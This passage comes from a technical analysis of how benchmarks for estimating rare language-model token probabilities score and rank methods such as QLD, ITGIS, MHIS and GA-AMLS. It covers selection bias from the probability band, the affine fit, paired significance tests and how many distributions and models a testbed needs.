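Statisticians have studied a similar problem in forecasting. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that a proper score can stop favoring honest forecasts when the evaluator keeps only the cases with extreme outcomes. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters can improve their scores by predicting a disaster every time.

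In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster knows and a random part that nobody can predict, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster predicts the known part, an "extremist" always adds 2.5 standard deviations to it, and a third forecaster always predicts the overall average.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
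|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Most of those outcomes had an unusually high random part, so even a perfect forecast of the known part was too low.

Choosing targets by reference probability has a similar effect on an estimator when the evidence about a token is inconclusive. Suppose the evidence implies a 1% chance that the token's probability is 10^-8 and a 99% chance that it is 10^-12. The expected value is about 10^-10. But the testbed scores the token only if its probability is 10^-8, so the estimate that scores best is 10^-8, about a hundred times the expected value.

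Estimating a token's probability also differs from forecasting because the true probability is a fixed number, while the outcome of a forecast is random even to someone who knows everything knowable in advance. A method that could compute this number exactly would gain nothing from exaggerating, apart from the small effect of noise in the reference counts. Lerch and colleagues likewise found that the perfect forecaster still scored best on extreme outcomes when the random part of the outcome was small.

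Current estimators are far from that situation. Log-uniform targets in the band have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 orders of magnitude, while Parulekar and Liu measured errors of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for QLD and GA-AMLS. Knowing the band is therefore often as informative as the estimate.

The weights in the SPB loss can create a related problem. Lerch and colleagues explain that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper. Parulekar and Liu weight each target by p^(α − 2 − γ), where p is its reference probability. They point out that the true probabilities still get the best possible score, which is correct. But for an estimator that is unsure of p, the best answer becomes the weighted average

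E[p^(α − 1 − γ)] / E[p^(α − 2 − γ)],

which equals the ordinary expected value only when α − γ = 2. If 10^-9 and 10^-7 are equally likely, the expected value is 5 × 10^-8. The best answer is 10^-8 at α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and 1.1 × 10^-9 at α = 1.5 and γ = 1. These settings favor estimates below the honest expected value, while selection by the band can favor estimates above it.

### An estimator that never goes below 10^-8

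An estimator could be exact for probabilities above 10^-8 and return 10^-8 for everything rarer. With log-uniform targets, three quarters of its estimates would be exact and the rest would be at most ten times too high. Its average Itakura–Saito loss would be about 0.14, while the lowest loss in any four-layer cell of Wu and Hilton's testbed is 0.55.

This estimator would be useless for deciding whether an event is rarer than 10^-8. It would be 10,000 times too high for a token with a probability of 10^-12 and a trillion times too high for one at 10^-20. The testbed would not reveal either error, because neither token would be a target.

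There are probably many such tokens. On *hex* with the four-layer model, only 135 of the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary fall inside the band. Most of the vocabulary probably lies below it, because tens of thousands of tokens seem unlikely to have probabilities above 10^-5 when the inputs are so uniform.

The reference run contains evidence about these tokens. If a token never appears in 2^32 inputs, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 7 × 10^-10, so an estimate of 10^-8 is at least 14 times too high. For 40,000 such tokens, estimates of 10^-8 each would imply about 1.7 million hits in the reference run, where none of them appeared.

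### Scoring tokens that never appeared

A builder could add these unseen tokens to the testbed as cases with an upper bound instead of a measured probability. The reference run has already counted them, so the only extra computation is running the estimators. On the two-layer model, QLD takes about 1.3 seconds per target and GA-AMLS about 408 seconds. With 32 unseen tokens for each of the eight distributions, QLD would take about six minutes and GA-AMLS about 29 hours.

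The existing scores don't work when the reference is zero. The Itakura–Saito loss can be infinite, and so can the SPB loss at α = 1.5 and γ = 0. Dropping the infinite term from the Itakura–Saito loss leaves only ln q for an unseen token, so a method could improve its score without limit by returning smaller and smaller estimates.

Lerch and colleagues describe a better approach, the censored likelihood score, for forecasts that give a full probability distribution. This score uses the exact outcome when it falls in the region of interest. For any other outcome, it uses only the probability that the forecast gave to landing outside the region. In their simulation, the perfect forecaster again scores better than the extremist, with 0.164 against 2.205 (lower is better).

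Each estimator in the testbed returns a single number, but that number implies a distribution for the reference count. If the estimate q were right, the count would have a mean of 2^32 × q, and the chance of no hits would be exp(−2^32 × q). The penalty for an unseen token can be −ln of that chance, or 2^32 × q. It would be 43 for an estimate of 10^-8, 0.43 for 10^-10 and 0.004 for 10^-12. Estimates too high to be consistent with zero hits therefore get a large penalty, while those too low for the reference run to distinguish get nearly equal penalties.

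A method that always returned zero would get a perfect score on unseen tokens, so a builder should report that score beside the one for ordinary targets. Unseen tokens can reveal that a method gives everything a substantial probability, but ordinary targets are needed to reveal that it gives too many events a probability near zero.

Even a good estimator will look slightly too high on the unseen tokens. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales, which follow a Poisson distribution, as the reference counts do. Every unsold item had a forecast above zero, so the forecasts for unsold items always look too high as a group. Similarly, a token with a true probability of 10^-10 has a 65% chance of never appearing in the reference run, but 10^-10 is still the right estimate even if it doesn't appear.

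Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. A builder could draw tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and group them by estimate. Tokens with estimates near 10^-8 should have an average count of about 43. For the estimator with a floor at 10^-8, that group's average would probably be close to zero, because unseen tokens would outnumber the rest.

This check can't replace a score for individual targets. A group of 1,000 tokens could have an average count of 43 because one token appeared 43,000 times and the others never did.

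Scoring unseen tokens as well would probably change how the existing methods compare. QLD's overestimates grow as targets get rarer, and if this continues below the band, QLD gives many unseen tokens far too high a probability. MHIS and ITGIS are penalized heavily for estimates of zero inside the band, but estimates of zero for unseen tokens would match the reference run.

### How the affine fit uses the band

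The affine fit turns every estimate of zero into the constant b. The best constant for a group of targets is their average reference probability, so the fit sets b close to the average for the targets estimated at zero, as long as this doesn't make the method's other small estimates much less accurate. Since every target's reference probability lies in the band, b usually does too.

Suppose a method is exact above 10^-7 and returns zero for everything rarer. With log-uniform targets, half of its estimates are zeros. The fit would set b to about 2 × 10^-8, which is a reasonable guess for a target between 10^-9 and 10^-7. The average loss after the fit would be about 0.39, even though the method gives no information about half of the targets except that they are below 10^-7.

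Leaving out each target's own reference probability doesn't prevent this, because the other targets come from the same band. If a cell had 256 targets and half of them got zeros, leaving one out would change b by at most about 3%.

A stricter test would separate the targets by rarity. In this example, the builder could fit the three constants on targets above 10^-7 and score the method on the rarer ones. The method returns no zeros above 10^-7, so fitting on those targets would not raise b. The method would then still return zeros for the rarer targets, and the loss would be infinite.

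The fit would also make the method's estimates worse on unseen tokens. An estimate of zero is compatible with the reference run, but the fit would raise it to 2 × 10^-8, about 30 times the upper bound.

### Why the 2024 and 2026 rankings disagree

Wu and Hilton and Parulekar and Liu used the same three models, eight input distributions and probability band. In 2024, both importance sampling methods beat QLD on average. In 2026, QLD beat both of them by a wide margin. These are the average losses on the four-layer model, where lower is better and only numbers in the same row are comparable:

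| Study and score | Affine fit | Version of QLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, Itakura–Saito | Yes | Original | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |
| Parulekar and Liu, SPB at α = 2 | No | Repaired | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |
| Parulekar and Liu, SPB at α = 1.5 | No | Repaired | 47 | 707 | 380 |

The fit, the score and the QLD code all changed between the two studies, so the published results don't isolate what put QLD ahead. They do rule out the move to α = 1.5, because QLD leads by a wide margin even at α = 2, where the SPB loss is almost the Itakura–Saito loss.

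The treatment of zeros is a more likely explanation. At α = 1.5, the SPB loss of an estimate of zero is about 2√(p/ε) − 4, the same as for an estimate of ε without the shift. In 2026, a zero therefore counted roughly as an estimate of 3.5 × 10^-12, which is nearly 300 times smaller than the band's lower edge. In 2024, the fit replaced zeros with a value typical of the targets.

The imaginary method that is exact above 10^-7 and returns zero below it would beat the original QLD under the 2024 procedure but lose to the repaired QLD under the 2026 one. With the fit used in 2024, its Itakura–Saito loss would be 0.39, compared with 2.16 for the original QLD. Without the fit, as in 2026, its SPB loss at α = 1.5 would be about 64, compared with 47 for the repaired QLD.

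The size of QLD's lead also depends on ε. Parulekar and Liu choose ε using the lowest probability in the band, so the band also affects their score through ε, without changing any estimates. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of MHIS and ITGIS fell steeply as ε grew. If most of MHIS's loss of 380 comes from estimates of zero, making ε a hundred times larger would cut that loss to about 40, close to QLD's. But an ε that large would be about a third of the lowest probability in the band and would distort the scores of the rarest targets.

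The repair to QLD corrected a numerical tolerance in the routine that chooses its direction. The original code treated some valid points near the boundary as violations. Parulekar and Liu report better results with the corrected version than those from 2024. Wu and Hilton had mentioned bugs they believed were harmless, but it is unclear whether this was one of them.

The repair alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because it doesn't affect the zeros from importance sampling. For the original QLD to do worse than MHIS in the last row, its average loss would have to exceed 380, which is the loss from estimates about 37,000 times too high.

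Removing the fit is therefore probably the main cause, but a few runs would settle the question:

- Apply the affine fit to the repaired QLD and compute its Itakura–Saito loss. If the loss stays near 2.16, the repair matters little to the 2024 ranking. If it falls below 1.48, the repaired QLD would have come first on the four-layer model in 2024.
- Score the original QLD without the fit, using the SPB loss at both values of α. Comparing this with the repaired version would show how much the repair contributes to the 2026 result.
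- Apply the fit to all three methods and compute the SPB loss at α = 1.5. If importance sampling leads again, the fit determines the ranking under either score.

Each comparison should use the same targets, since the two studies may have drawn different tokens from the band. Running both versions of QLD on all 5,926 targets would take under five hours, at 1.3 seconds per target for each version. If the importance sampling estimates are still available, the remaining work is only rescoring.

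A tester can't tell directly from either ranking which method to use. The 2024 procedure applies a correction to importance sampling that a tester couldn't compute, and the 2026 procedure penalizes zeros by an amount that depends heavily on ε. A simple compromise is to choose a minimum estimate, such as 10^-10, before looking at any results and apply it to every method. The minimum would still be arbitrary, but the treatment of zeros would be explicit and independent of each method's errors.

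### Tuning on more common tokens

Wu and Hilton tune the temperature on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3. These probabilities are above the band and high enough for ordinary sampling to work, so the tuning avoids the leakage in the affine fit. But the best temperature for a common token may not suit a rare one.

A token with probability 10^-4 should appear about 6.6 times in 65,536 ordinary samples, so a method can estimate its probability reasonably well with a high temperature that barely changes the distribution. For a token with probability 10^-8, the same setting would almost always give an estimate of zero.

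This may have happened to ITGIS on the four-layer model. Its tuned temperatures were unusually high on *hex* and *icl*, the two distributions where its SPB losses at α = 1.5 are highest (1,520 and 940). But ITGIS may instead be unable to find good changes to those distributions, in which case no temperature would help much.

The mismatch should matter less where ITGIS works well. Suppose the gap between the target's logit and the highest competing logit follows a normal distribution, and importance sampling shifts its mean. A temperature that makes a target with a probability of 10^-4 appear in half of the samples would make a target with a probability of 10^-8 appear in about 3%. This is less efficient but still gives about 2,000 hits in 65,536 samples.

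GA-AMLS may also do worse, because its result depends on the tail of the fitted activation distribution. However, Parulekar and Liu's choice of a Student-t distribution over a normal one carried over from common tokens to rare *hex* targets. On the tuning tokens, the normal versions had a median loss about five times higher.

Choosing the degrees of freedom is harder. At the point where a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a tail probability of 10^-4, one with 3 gives a probability about 12 times higher. At the point where the first gives 10^-8, the difference is about 450 times. Tokens near 10^-4 therefore provide much weaker evidence about which setting is right for the rarest targets. QLD avoids this problem because it has no comparable setting to tune in each cell.

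Wu and Hilton note that tuning on rarer tokens might improve the results. But a tester would need about 100 million samples to get ten hits on a token with a probability of 10^-7, far more than the methods themselves use. With fewer samples, a tester could tune separately on tokens with probabilities near 10^-3, 10^-4 and 10^-5, then extrapolate the trend. In the normal example above, the best temperature falls by about a quarter between 10^-3 and 10^-5, and by about another quarter between 10^-5 and 10^-8.

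## What the published comparisons establish

Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling beats QLD, with ITGIS doing better on smaller models and MHIS on larger ones. Parulekar and Liu conclude that GA-AMLS often beats QLD when the score penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally. Both teams plot averages over the eight input distributions with error bands, but they don't test the differences between methods. The test results below are new calculations from their tables.

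### What counts as one trial

A test of a difference depends on the number of independent trials. The testbed has 5,926 targets, 24 cells, eight input distributions and three models, and a reader could mistake any of these numbers for the sample size.

The number of trials in a comparison depends on the question. For whether ITGIS beats QLD on other rare tokens under *spanish* on the two-layer model, the 256 targets are a proper sample, because Wu and Hilton drew them at random from the eligible tokens. But people who read a ranking usually want to know which method would do better on a new kind of input. For that question the 256 targets count as one trial, because they share one model and one input distribution, and adding more *spanish* targets would not help predict which method does better on Python code.

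The targets in a cell are also not fully independent for two other reasons. QLD uses the same 65,536 activations for every target in a cell, so one unusual activation can raise many of its estimates, while ITGIS and MHIS draw new samples for each target. The affine fit links the targets for all methods, because a few badly estimated targets can change the correction applied to the others.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, a standard reference on comparing machine learning methods, defines the sample size as the number of data sets, however many examples each one contains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much the grouping of examples can matter on DROP, a reading test for language models that has many questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score was about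 three times as large as when every question counted as independent.

The 24 cells aren't independent trials, because each distribution appears three times, once for each of three models that share their training data, vocabulary and width. A distribution that suits a method on one model often suits it on the others. For example, MHIS beats QLD on *icl* with all three models.

That leaves eight trials, which are not fully independent. *Colon* and *if* draw from the same Python tokens with the same weights and differ only in one fixed token. *Caps*, *english* and *icl* all take their weights from English text. Wu and Hilton chose the distributions themselves, so the tests below apply at best to other distributions of a similar kind.

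Repeated runs would not make up for the small number of distributions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise from rerunning a model on the same questions from the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models answer the same questions on an ordinary benchmark, rerunning usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging several runs helps a lot. But the estimates from QLD and GA-AMLS barely change between runs, so the choice of distributions adds more noise for these methods. Parulekar and Liu didn't repeat the runs of ITGIS or MHIS, whose estimates may vary more.

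### Importance sampling against QLD

The simplest fair comparison averages each method's loss over the three models, separately for each distribution, and then subtracts one method's average from the other's. On *camel*, for example, ITGIS has an average Itakura–Saito loss of 1.74 and QLD has one of 2.26, a difference of −0.52. Each pair of methods has eight such differences, one per distribution, and a negative difference favors the method named first.

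| Distribution | ITGIS minus QLD | MHIS minus QLD | ITGIS minus MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *hex* | −0.06 | −0.74 | 0.68 |
| *camel* | −0.52 | −0.14 | −0.39 |
| *colon* | −0.06 | −0.58 | 0.52 |
| *if* | −0.31 | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| *caps* | −0.46 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| *english* | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| *spanish* | −0.17 | 0.59 | −0.75 |
| *icl* | −0.75 | −1.38 | 0.64 |
| Mean | −0.32 | −0.42 | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
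| t | −3.8 | −2.1 | 0.6 |
| p | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.58 |

The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √8. The p-value is the chance of a t at least this far from zero if the two methods were equally good on average over distributions like these. With eight differences, p is below the usual 0.05 threshold when t is above 2.36 or below −2.36.

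ITGIS beats QLD on all eight distributions, though only by a small margin on *hex* and *colon*. MHIS has a larger average advantage over QLD, but the evidence for it is weaker because the advantage varies widely, from a very large win on *icl* to a clear loss on *spanish*. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, QLD would have about a one in four chance of beating MHIS on a ninth distribution of this kind, and about a one in eight chance of beating ITGIS.

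Whether the result for MHIS is statistically significant depends on the sample size used. With the eight distributions as the sample, the average advantage of 0.42 has a p-value of 0.07. If all 24 cells counted as independent, the same advantage would have a t-statistic of −3.1 and a p-value of 0.005.

Wu and Hilton also report squared error in log space, with a separate affine fit. By this measure, the advantage over QLD has a t of −3.3 for ITGIS and −2.8 for MHIS, and both p-values are below 0.03. ITGIS now does worse than QLD on *colon*, and MHIS still does worse on *spanish*. So the claim that importance sampling beats QLD is well supported on this testbed when the estimates are fitted, though the evidence is more consistent for ITGIS than for MHIS.

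Neither importance sampling method is clearly better overall on either score. MHIS has the lower average Itakura–Saito loss, 1.56 against 1.66, but on a typical distribution their losses differ by several times that gap, and either method can have the lower loss.

### Small models and large models

Wu and Hilton's second claim is about how the performance of the two importance sampling methods changes with model size. The table gives the loss of ITGIS minus the loss of MHIS, so the mean is negative when ITGIS has the lower average loss.

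| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | t | Distributions where ITGIS wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | −0.18 | 0.64 | −0.8 | 5 of 8 |
| Two layers | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 4 of 8 |
| Four layers | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.6 | 3 of 8 |
| Change from one layer to four | 0.63 | 1.09 | 1.6 | |

The means move in the direction that Wu and Hilton describe, but no method is clearly better on any of the three models. The last row is a more direct test of the claim because it measures how much the balance shifts towards MHIS as the model grows. The average shift is fairly large, but p is about 0.15. The balance shifts strongly towards MHIS on *icl*, *caps* and *if*, and strongly away from it on *english*.

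The evidence for the claim is stronger under log-space squared error, where the balance shifts towards MHIS on seven of the eight distributions (t = 3.1, p ≈ 0.02). However, Wu and Hilton didn't retune the temperatures for this score.

The testbed has only one model of each size, so even a shift on all eight distributions could come from a peculiarity of the four-layer model rather than from its size. Another four-layer model, trained from a different random starting point, might respond differently to the same inputs. The results therefore don't establish the claim about size, but it is a reasonable hypothesis, and the explanation that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens makes it more plausible.

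### Why error bands can mislead

In Wu and Hilton's plot of average losses, each method has a band that extends one standard error above and below its average. On the four-layer model, the published losses give these bands:

| Method | Average loss | Band |
|---|---|---|
| QLD | 2.16 | 2.03 to 2.29 |
| ITGIS | 1.92 | 1.77 to 2.08 |
| MHIS | 1.48 | 1.25 to 1.70 |

On this model, the paired differences give stronger evidence that ITGIS is better than QLD (t = −3.5) than that MHIS is (t = −2.7). A reader who looked only at the bands would probably conclude that MHIS is clearly better than QLD and that ITGIS may not be, because the MHIS band is far below the QLD band while the ITGIS band overlaps it.

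This happens because the width of a band comes largely from differences between the distributions. QLD and ITGIS both have low losses on *english* and high losses on *hex*, so each has a wide band, but the gap between them stays fairly steady. For two methods A and B, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The bands show the first two terms but leave out the covariance, which measures how much the two methods' losses rise and fall together. On the four-layer model, the losses of QLD and ITGIS have a correlation of 0.89 across distributions. Combining the two bands as if they came from independent experiments would give a standard error of 0.20 for the difference, instead of the correct 0.07.

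For QLD and MHIS the correlation is 0.04, so pairing makes almost no difference. The noise depends on which two methods a reader compares, so one band per method can't be right for both comparisons. Wang makes the same point about leaderboards, where one error bar per model can't in general be right for every pair. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences with their own standard errors. For this testbed, a plot with eight dots for each pair of methods would be enough.

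### Rank tests

The t-test works best when the differences are roughly normally distributed, and eight values are too few to check that. An extreme win can also weaken the evidence for the winning method. MHIS beats QLD by 1.38 on *icl*. If it had won there by only 0.74, the evidence for MHIS would have been slightly stronger, with a t of −2.2 instead of −2.1, because the standard deviation would have shrunk proportionally more than the mean difference.

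Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods. It uses the order of the differences and ignores their exact sizes. For MHIS and QLD, it works like this:

1. Rank the eight differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. *Camel* gets rank 1 and *icl* gets rank 8.
2. Add up the ranks of the distributions on which each method won. QLD won only on *spanish*, which has rank 6, so its total is 6. The total for MHIS is 30.
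3. Work out how often chance alone would give a result this lopsided. If the methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, which gives 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns. In 28 of them, one of the methods has a total of 6 or less, so p is 28/256, or 0.11.

The eight differences between ITGIS and QLD all have the same sign. Only two of the 256 possible sign patterns are that extreme, so p is 0.008. For ITGIS and MHIS, p is 0.55.

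The sign test is even simpler, since it only counts wins. MHIS beat QLD on seven of the eight distributions, which gives a p of 0.07. A method has to win on all eight to reach 0.05. The sign test makes the fewest assumptions, but it counts ITGIS's narrow win on *hex* the same as its large win on *icl*.

Running three tests at the 0.05 level raises the chance of at least one false positive to up to 15%. Holm's procedure, which Demšar also describes, keeps it to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. The result for ITGIS against QLD passes, with a p-value of 0.008 and a threshold of 0.017, but the result for MHIS against QLD fails, with a p-value of 0.11 and a threshold of 0.025. Under log-space squared error, the p-values are 0.016 and 0.023, and both results just pass.

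Wu and Hilton's table has five methods, counting GLD and the constant, which makes ten possible pairs. Testing all ten would require a p-value below 0.005 for the first result, but the smallest p-value that eight distributions can give is 0.008, so even a method that won on all eight would not reach significance. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which few comparisons matter.

#### Testing all the methods together

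The Friedman test asks whether a group of methods differs at all. It ranks the methods on each distribution and compares their average ranks, which here are 1.50 for MHIS, 1.63 for ITGIS and 2.88 for QLD. With n distributions, m methods and average ranks R, the statistic is

12n / (m(m + 1)) × (ΣR² − m(m + 1)²/4).

For n = 8 and m = 3 this gives 9.25, with a p-value of about 0.01. So at least one of the three methods differs from the others, but the test doesn't identify which.

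Demšar suggests following it with the Nemenyi test when researchers want to compare every pair of methods. Two methods differ significantly if the gap between their average ranks exceeds q × √(m(m + 1)/(6n)), where q comes from a table. For three methods the required gap is 1.17. QLD's average rank is 1.38 behind that of MHIS and 1.25 behind that of ITGIS, so both importance sampling methods would count as significantly better than QLD.

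Adding two weak baselines, GLD and the constant, doesn't change the losses of the other three methods. It doesn't change their ranks either, because the baselines come fourth and fifth on every distribution when averaged over the three models. But the required gap rises to 2.16 with five methods, so neither importance sampling method is significantly better than QLD any more.

In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) criticize the Nemenyi test for this reason. They show that extra methods can also create a significant difference between two methods that perform equally well. A researcher could accidentally cause this by including several weaker versions of a new method. Benavoli et al. recommend the Wilcoxon or sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of comparisons, because those tests use only the two methods being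 compared.

#### What a small p-value leaves open

A small difference can have a p-value of 0.008. GLD beats the constant on all eight distributions, which gives the same p-value as the comparison of ITGIS with QLD. But GLD's average advantage is only 0.12, about as much as ordinary sampling might gain from the affine fit.

A small p-value also does not mean that the result would hold under a different way of scoring. At α = 1.5 and without the affine fit, Parulekar and Liu's tables show that QLD has a lower loss than ITGIS, averaged over the three models, on all eight distributions. The Wilcoxon test again gives p = 0.008, but now in favor of QLD. Each result is consistent across distributions, so chance in the choice of distributions is a poor explanation for the disagreement. The changes between the two studies, described earlier, are a better one.

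### How *hex* decides an average

GA-AMLS against QLD on the two-layer model shows how much can depend on one distribution. These are the SPB losses at α = 1.5 and γ = 0:

| Distribution | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| *hex* | 66.2 | 272.6 |
| *camel* | 93.0 | 27.8 |
| *colon* | 48.0 | 12.6 |
| *if* | 48.4 | 7.3 |
| *caps* | 56.8 | 20.6 |
| *english* | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| *spanish* | 61.2 | 15.0 |
| *icl* | 38.1 | 28.9 |

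GA-AMLS wins on six of the eight distributions, mostly by a wide margin. It loses narrowly on *english* and very badly on *hex*, which contributes two thirds of its total. Different ways of combining the same numbers therefore give very different results:

| Way of combining | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, each distribution counts equally | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| Mean, each target counts equally | 53.0 | 39.8 |
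| Mean without *hex* | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| Median of the eight distributions | 52.6 | 21.0 |

QLD's figure barely changes, while GA-AMLS's falls by more than half. GA-AMLS has a clear lead when each target counts equally only because *hex* has fewer targets, and raising the band's lower edge would reverse that lead. The shortage of rare tokens under *hex* is unrelated to the quality of either method.

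If underestimates cause the high loss on *hex*, nearly all of that loss could come from estimates of zero for as few as 13 of its 159 targets. The near tie between the two methods would then depend on those 13 tokens, out of 1,951 targets on this model.

Demšar warns that when results are averaged over data sets, one complete failure can outweigh fair results on all the others. Sometimes a tester wants a failure to count this heavily. A company that needs a method to be safe on every kind of input should care about *hex*, because GA-AMLS repeatedly fails there. Dropping *hex* after seeing the results would hide this failure.

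The median is a better summary of typical performance because it includes all eight distributions and limits the influence of any one of them. It should appear beside the individual results, since a median of 21.0 does not show that one loss was 272.6.

The test results also depend on whether *hex* is included. On the two-layer model, the difference between GA-AMLS and QLD has a t of −0.1 and a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.25. Without *hex*, t would be −3.7 and p would be 0.03, but nobody decided to leave out *hex* before seeing the data.

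Averaged over the three models, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on seven of the eight distributions, as Parulekar and Liu note, but the evidence for its advantage is modest. Against QLD alone, a sign test gives p = 0.07. A Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.20, because the largest difference is on *hex*, the one distribution where QLD does better. The result is firm only on the one-layer model, where GA-AMLS beats QLD on every distribution.

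At α = 2, which penalizes underestimates far more than overestimates, the result is reversed and much more consistent. QLD has a lower loss than GA-AMLS in all 24 cells. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to QLD's tendency to overestimate, which protects it from the heaviest penalties. Their tables therefore support choosing QLD when underestimates are the main worry more strongly than they support choosing GA-AMLS when both kinds of error matter equally.

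## How many distributions, models and targets are needed

Testing on eight distributions and three models leaves several comparisons between methods unresolved. Adding distributions, models, targets or repeat runs could make the ranking firmer, but by very different amounts. The variances and sample sizes below are new calculations from the published tables, unless the text cites a source.

### Splitting a difference into parts

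Take two methods, A and B, and let d be A's loss minus B's loss for one run on one target. Then

d = μ + M + D + I + T + R.

- μ is the average difference over all the models and distributions that the ranking is meant to cover.
- M is the extra difference on this model, whatever the distribution.
- D is the extra difference on this distribution, whatever the model.
- I is the interaction, an extra difference that appears only when this model meets this distribution.
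- T is the extra difference on this target.
- R is the luck of this run.

Averaged over the 24 cells, the Itakura–Saito loss of ITGIS exceeds that of MHIS by 0.10. The average difference is 0.34 higher than this for the four-layer model and 0.53 higher for *icl*. If these two effects simply added, the difference for *icl* on the four-layer model would be about 1, but it is 1.75. The extra 0.75 or so is the interaction between model and distribution, plus some noise from the choice of targets and from the runs.

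Now suppose a testbed has a models, b distributions, c targets in each cell and r runs on each target, all drawn independently. An average of a independent values has 1/a of their variance, so the models contribute σ²_M/a. Every cell with the same distribution shares the same D, so there are only b independent values of D, however many cells there are. The interaction has one value per cell, which makes ab of them. The variance of the overall average is therefore

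σ²_M/a + σ²_D/b + σ²_I/(ab) + σ²_T/(abc) + σ²_R/(abcr).

The number of targets, c, appears only in the last two terms, so unlimited targets would eliminate those terms but leave the first three unchanged.

Psychologists have the same problem when a group of people all respond to the same stimuli, such as words or pictures. *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that adding people raises a study's chance of detecting a real difference (its power) only up to a limit set by the number of stimuli.

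### How large each part is

Wu and Hilton published one average loss per cell, which is enough to estimate the model and distribution variances. The eight distribution averages for ITGIS minus MHIS have a variance of 0.255. Each averages three cells, so this variance includes a third of the cell-specific variance, and that third is 0.13. Subtracting it leaves about 0.12 for the distributions themselves.

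| Source of variance | ITGIS minus QLD | MHIS minus QLD | ITGIS minus MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Distribution | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Cell (interaction, targets and runs) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The figures for models are very rough because they come from only three models. The true values could be zero or several times larger. The figures in the other rows are better but still imprecise.

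The last row combines three parts that cell averages can't separate, but we can guess the share due to targets. For the constant baseline on log-uniform targets, the loss has a standard deviation of about 1.9 across targets. The difference between two methods probably varies more, so 3 seems a reasonable guess for its standard deviation. With 256 targets, this would add 3²/256, or 0.035, to the variance of each cell's average, which is less than a tenth of the 0.39 for ITGIS minus MHIS.

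This table uses these figures to show how the standard error of the average difference between ITGIS and MHIS would change with a larger testbed:

| Testbed | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 3 models, 8 distributions, 256 targets per cell | 0.22 |
| The same with unlimited targets | 0.22 |
| 3 models, 32 distributions | 0.16 |
| 12 models, 8 distributions | 0.15 |
| 12 models, 32 distributions | 0.10 |

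Unlimited targets would lower the standard error only from 0.221 to 0.218. Quadrupling the number of either models or distributions would lower it by more than a quarter, but whichever was not increased would then be the main source of error.

### Repeat runs

Extra runs of QLD or GA-AMLS on the same target barely help to rank the two methods. In the repeat runs by Parulekar and Liu, run-to-run noise accounts for at most 1.2% of the variance of the log error in any cell, and for 0.2% in the median cell. For GA-AMLS, the median standard deviation between runs on one target is at most 0.10 orders of magnitude, while the standard deviation of its average error across targets is 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The corresponding figures for QLD are at most 0.04 and 0.6 to 1.8.

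Even at 1.2%, averaging five runs per target would reduce the variance by less than 1%. Running the method once on five times as many targets would reduce the part of the variance due to targets by 80%. GA-AMLS takes about 408 seconds per target on the two-layer model, so the four extra runs on 264 targets took roughly 120 hours. In that time, the method could have been run on another 1,056 targets. The repeats were still worth doing once, because nobody could have known beforehand that the noise was so small.

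ITGIS and MHIS still need the same check. If a method finds one input that produces the target in its first run and none in its second, its estimate drops from a positive number to zero. On the two-layer model, ITGIS takes 72 seconds per target and MHIS takes 132, so a second run of both on 100 targets would take less than six hours. Half the average squared difference between the two runs' losses estimates the noise of a single run.

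Campelo and Takahashi (2019), in *Sample size estimation for power and efficiency in the experimental comparison of algorithms*, choose the number of problem instances to reach the desired power. They separately choose the number of runs on each instance to measure the difference between algorithms precisely enough on that instance. When testing estimators, the instances are distributions, or models if the question is about new models.

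### Distributions needed to detect a gap

If a real gap between two methods is δ and the gap varies between distributions with a standard deviation of σ, the number of distributions needed is about

n = 7.85 × (σ/δ)².

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 is for 80% power. A t-test on a small sample needs about two more distributions than the formula gives.

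| Comparison | Observed gap | Standard deviation | Distributions to detect the observed gap | Distributions to detect a gap of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS and QLD, three models | 0.32 | 0.24 | 5 | 8 |
| MHIS and QLD, three models | 0.42 | 0.56 | 14 | 40 |
| ITGIS and MHIS, four-layer model | 0.44 | 0.78 | 25 | 77 |
| ITGIS and MHIS, three models | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 190 | 32 |

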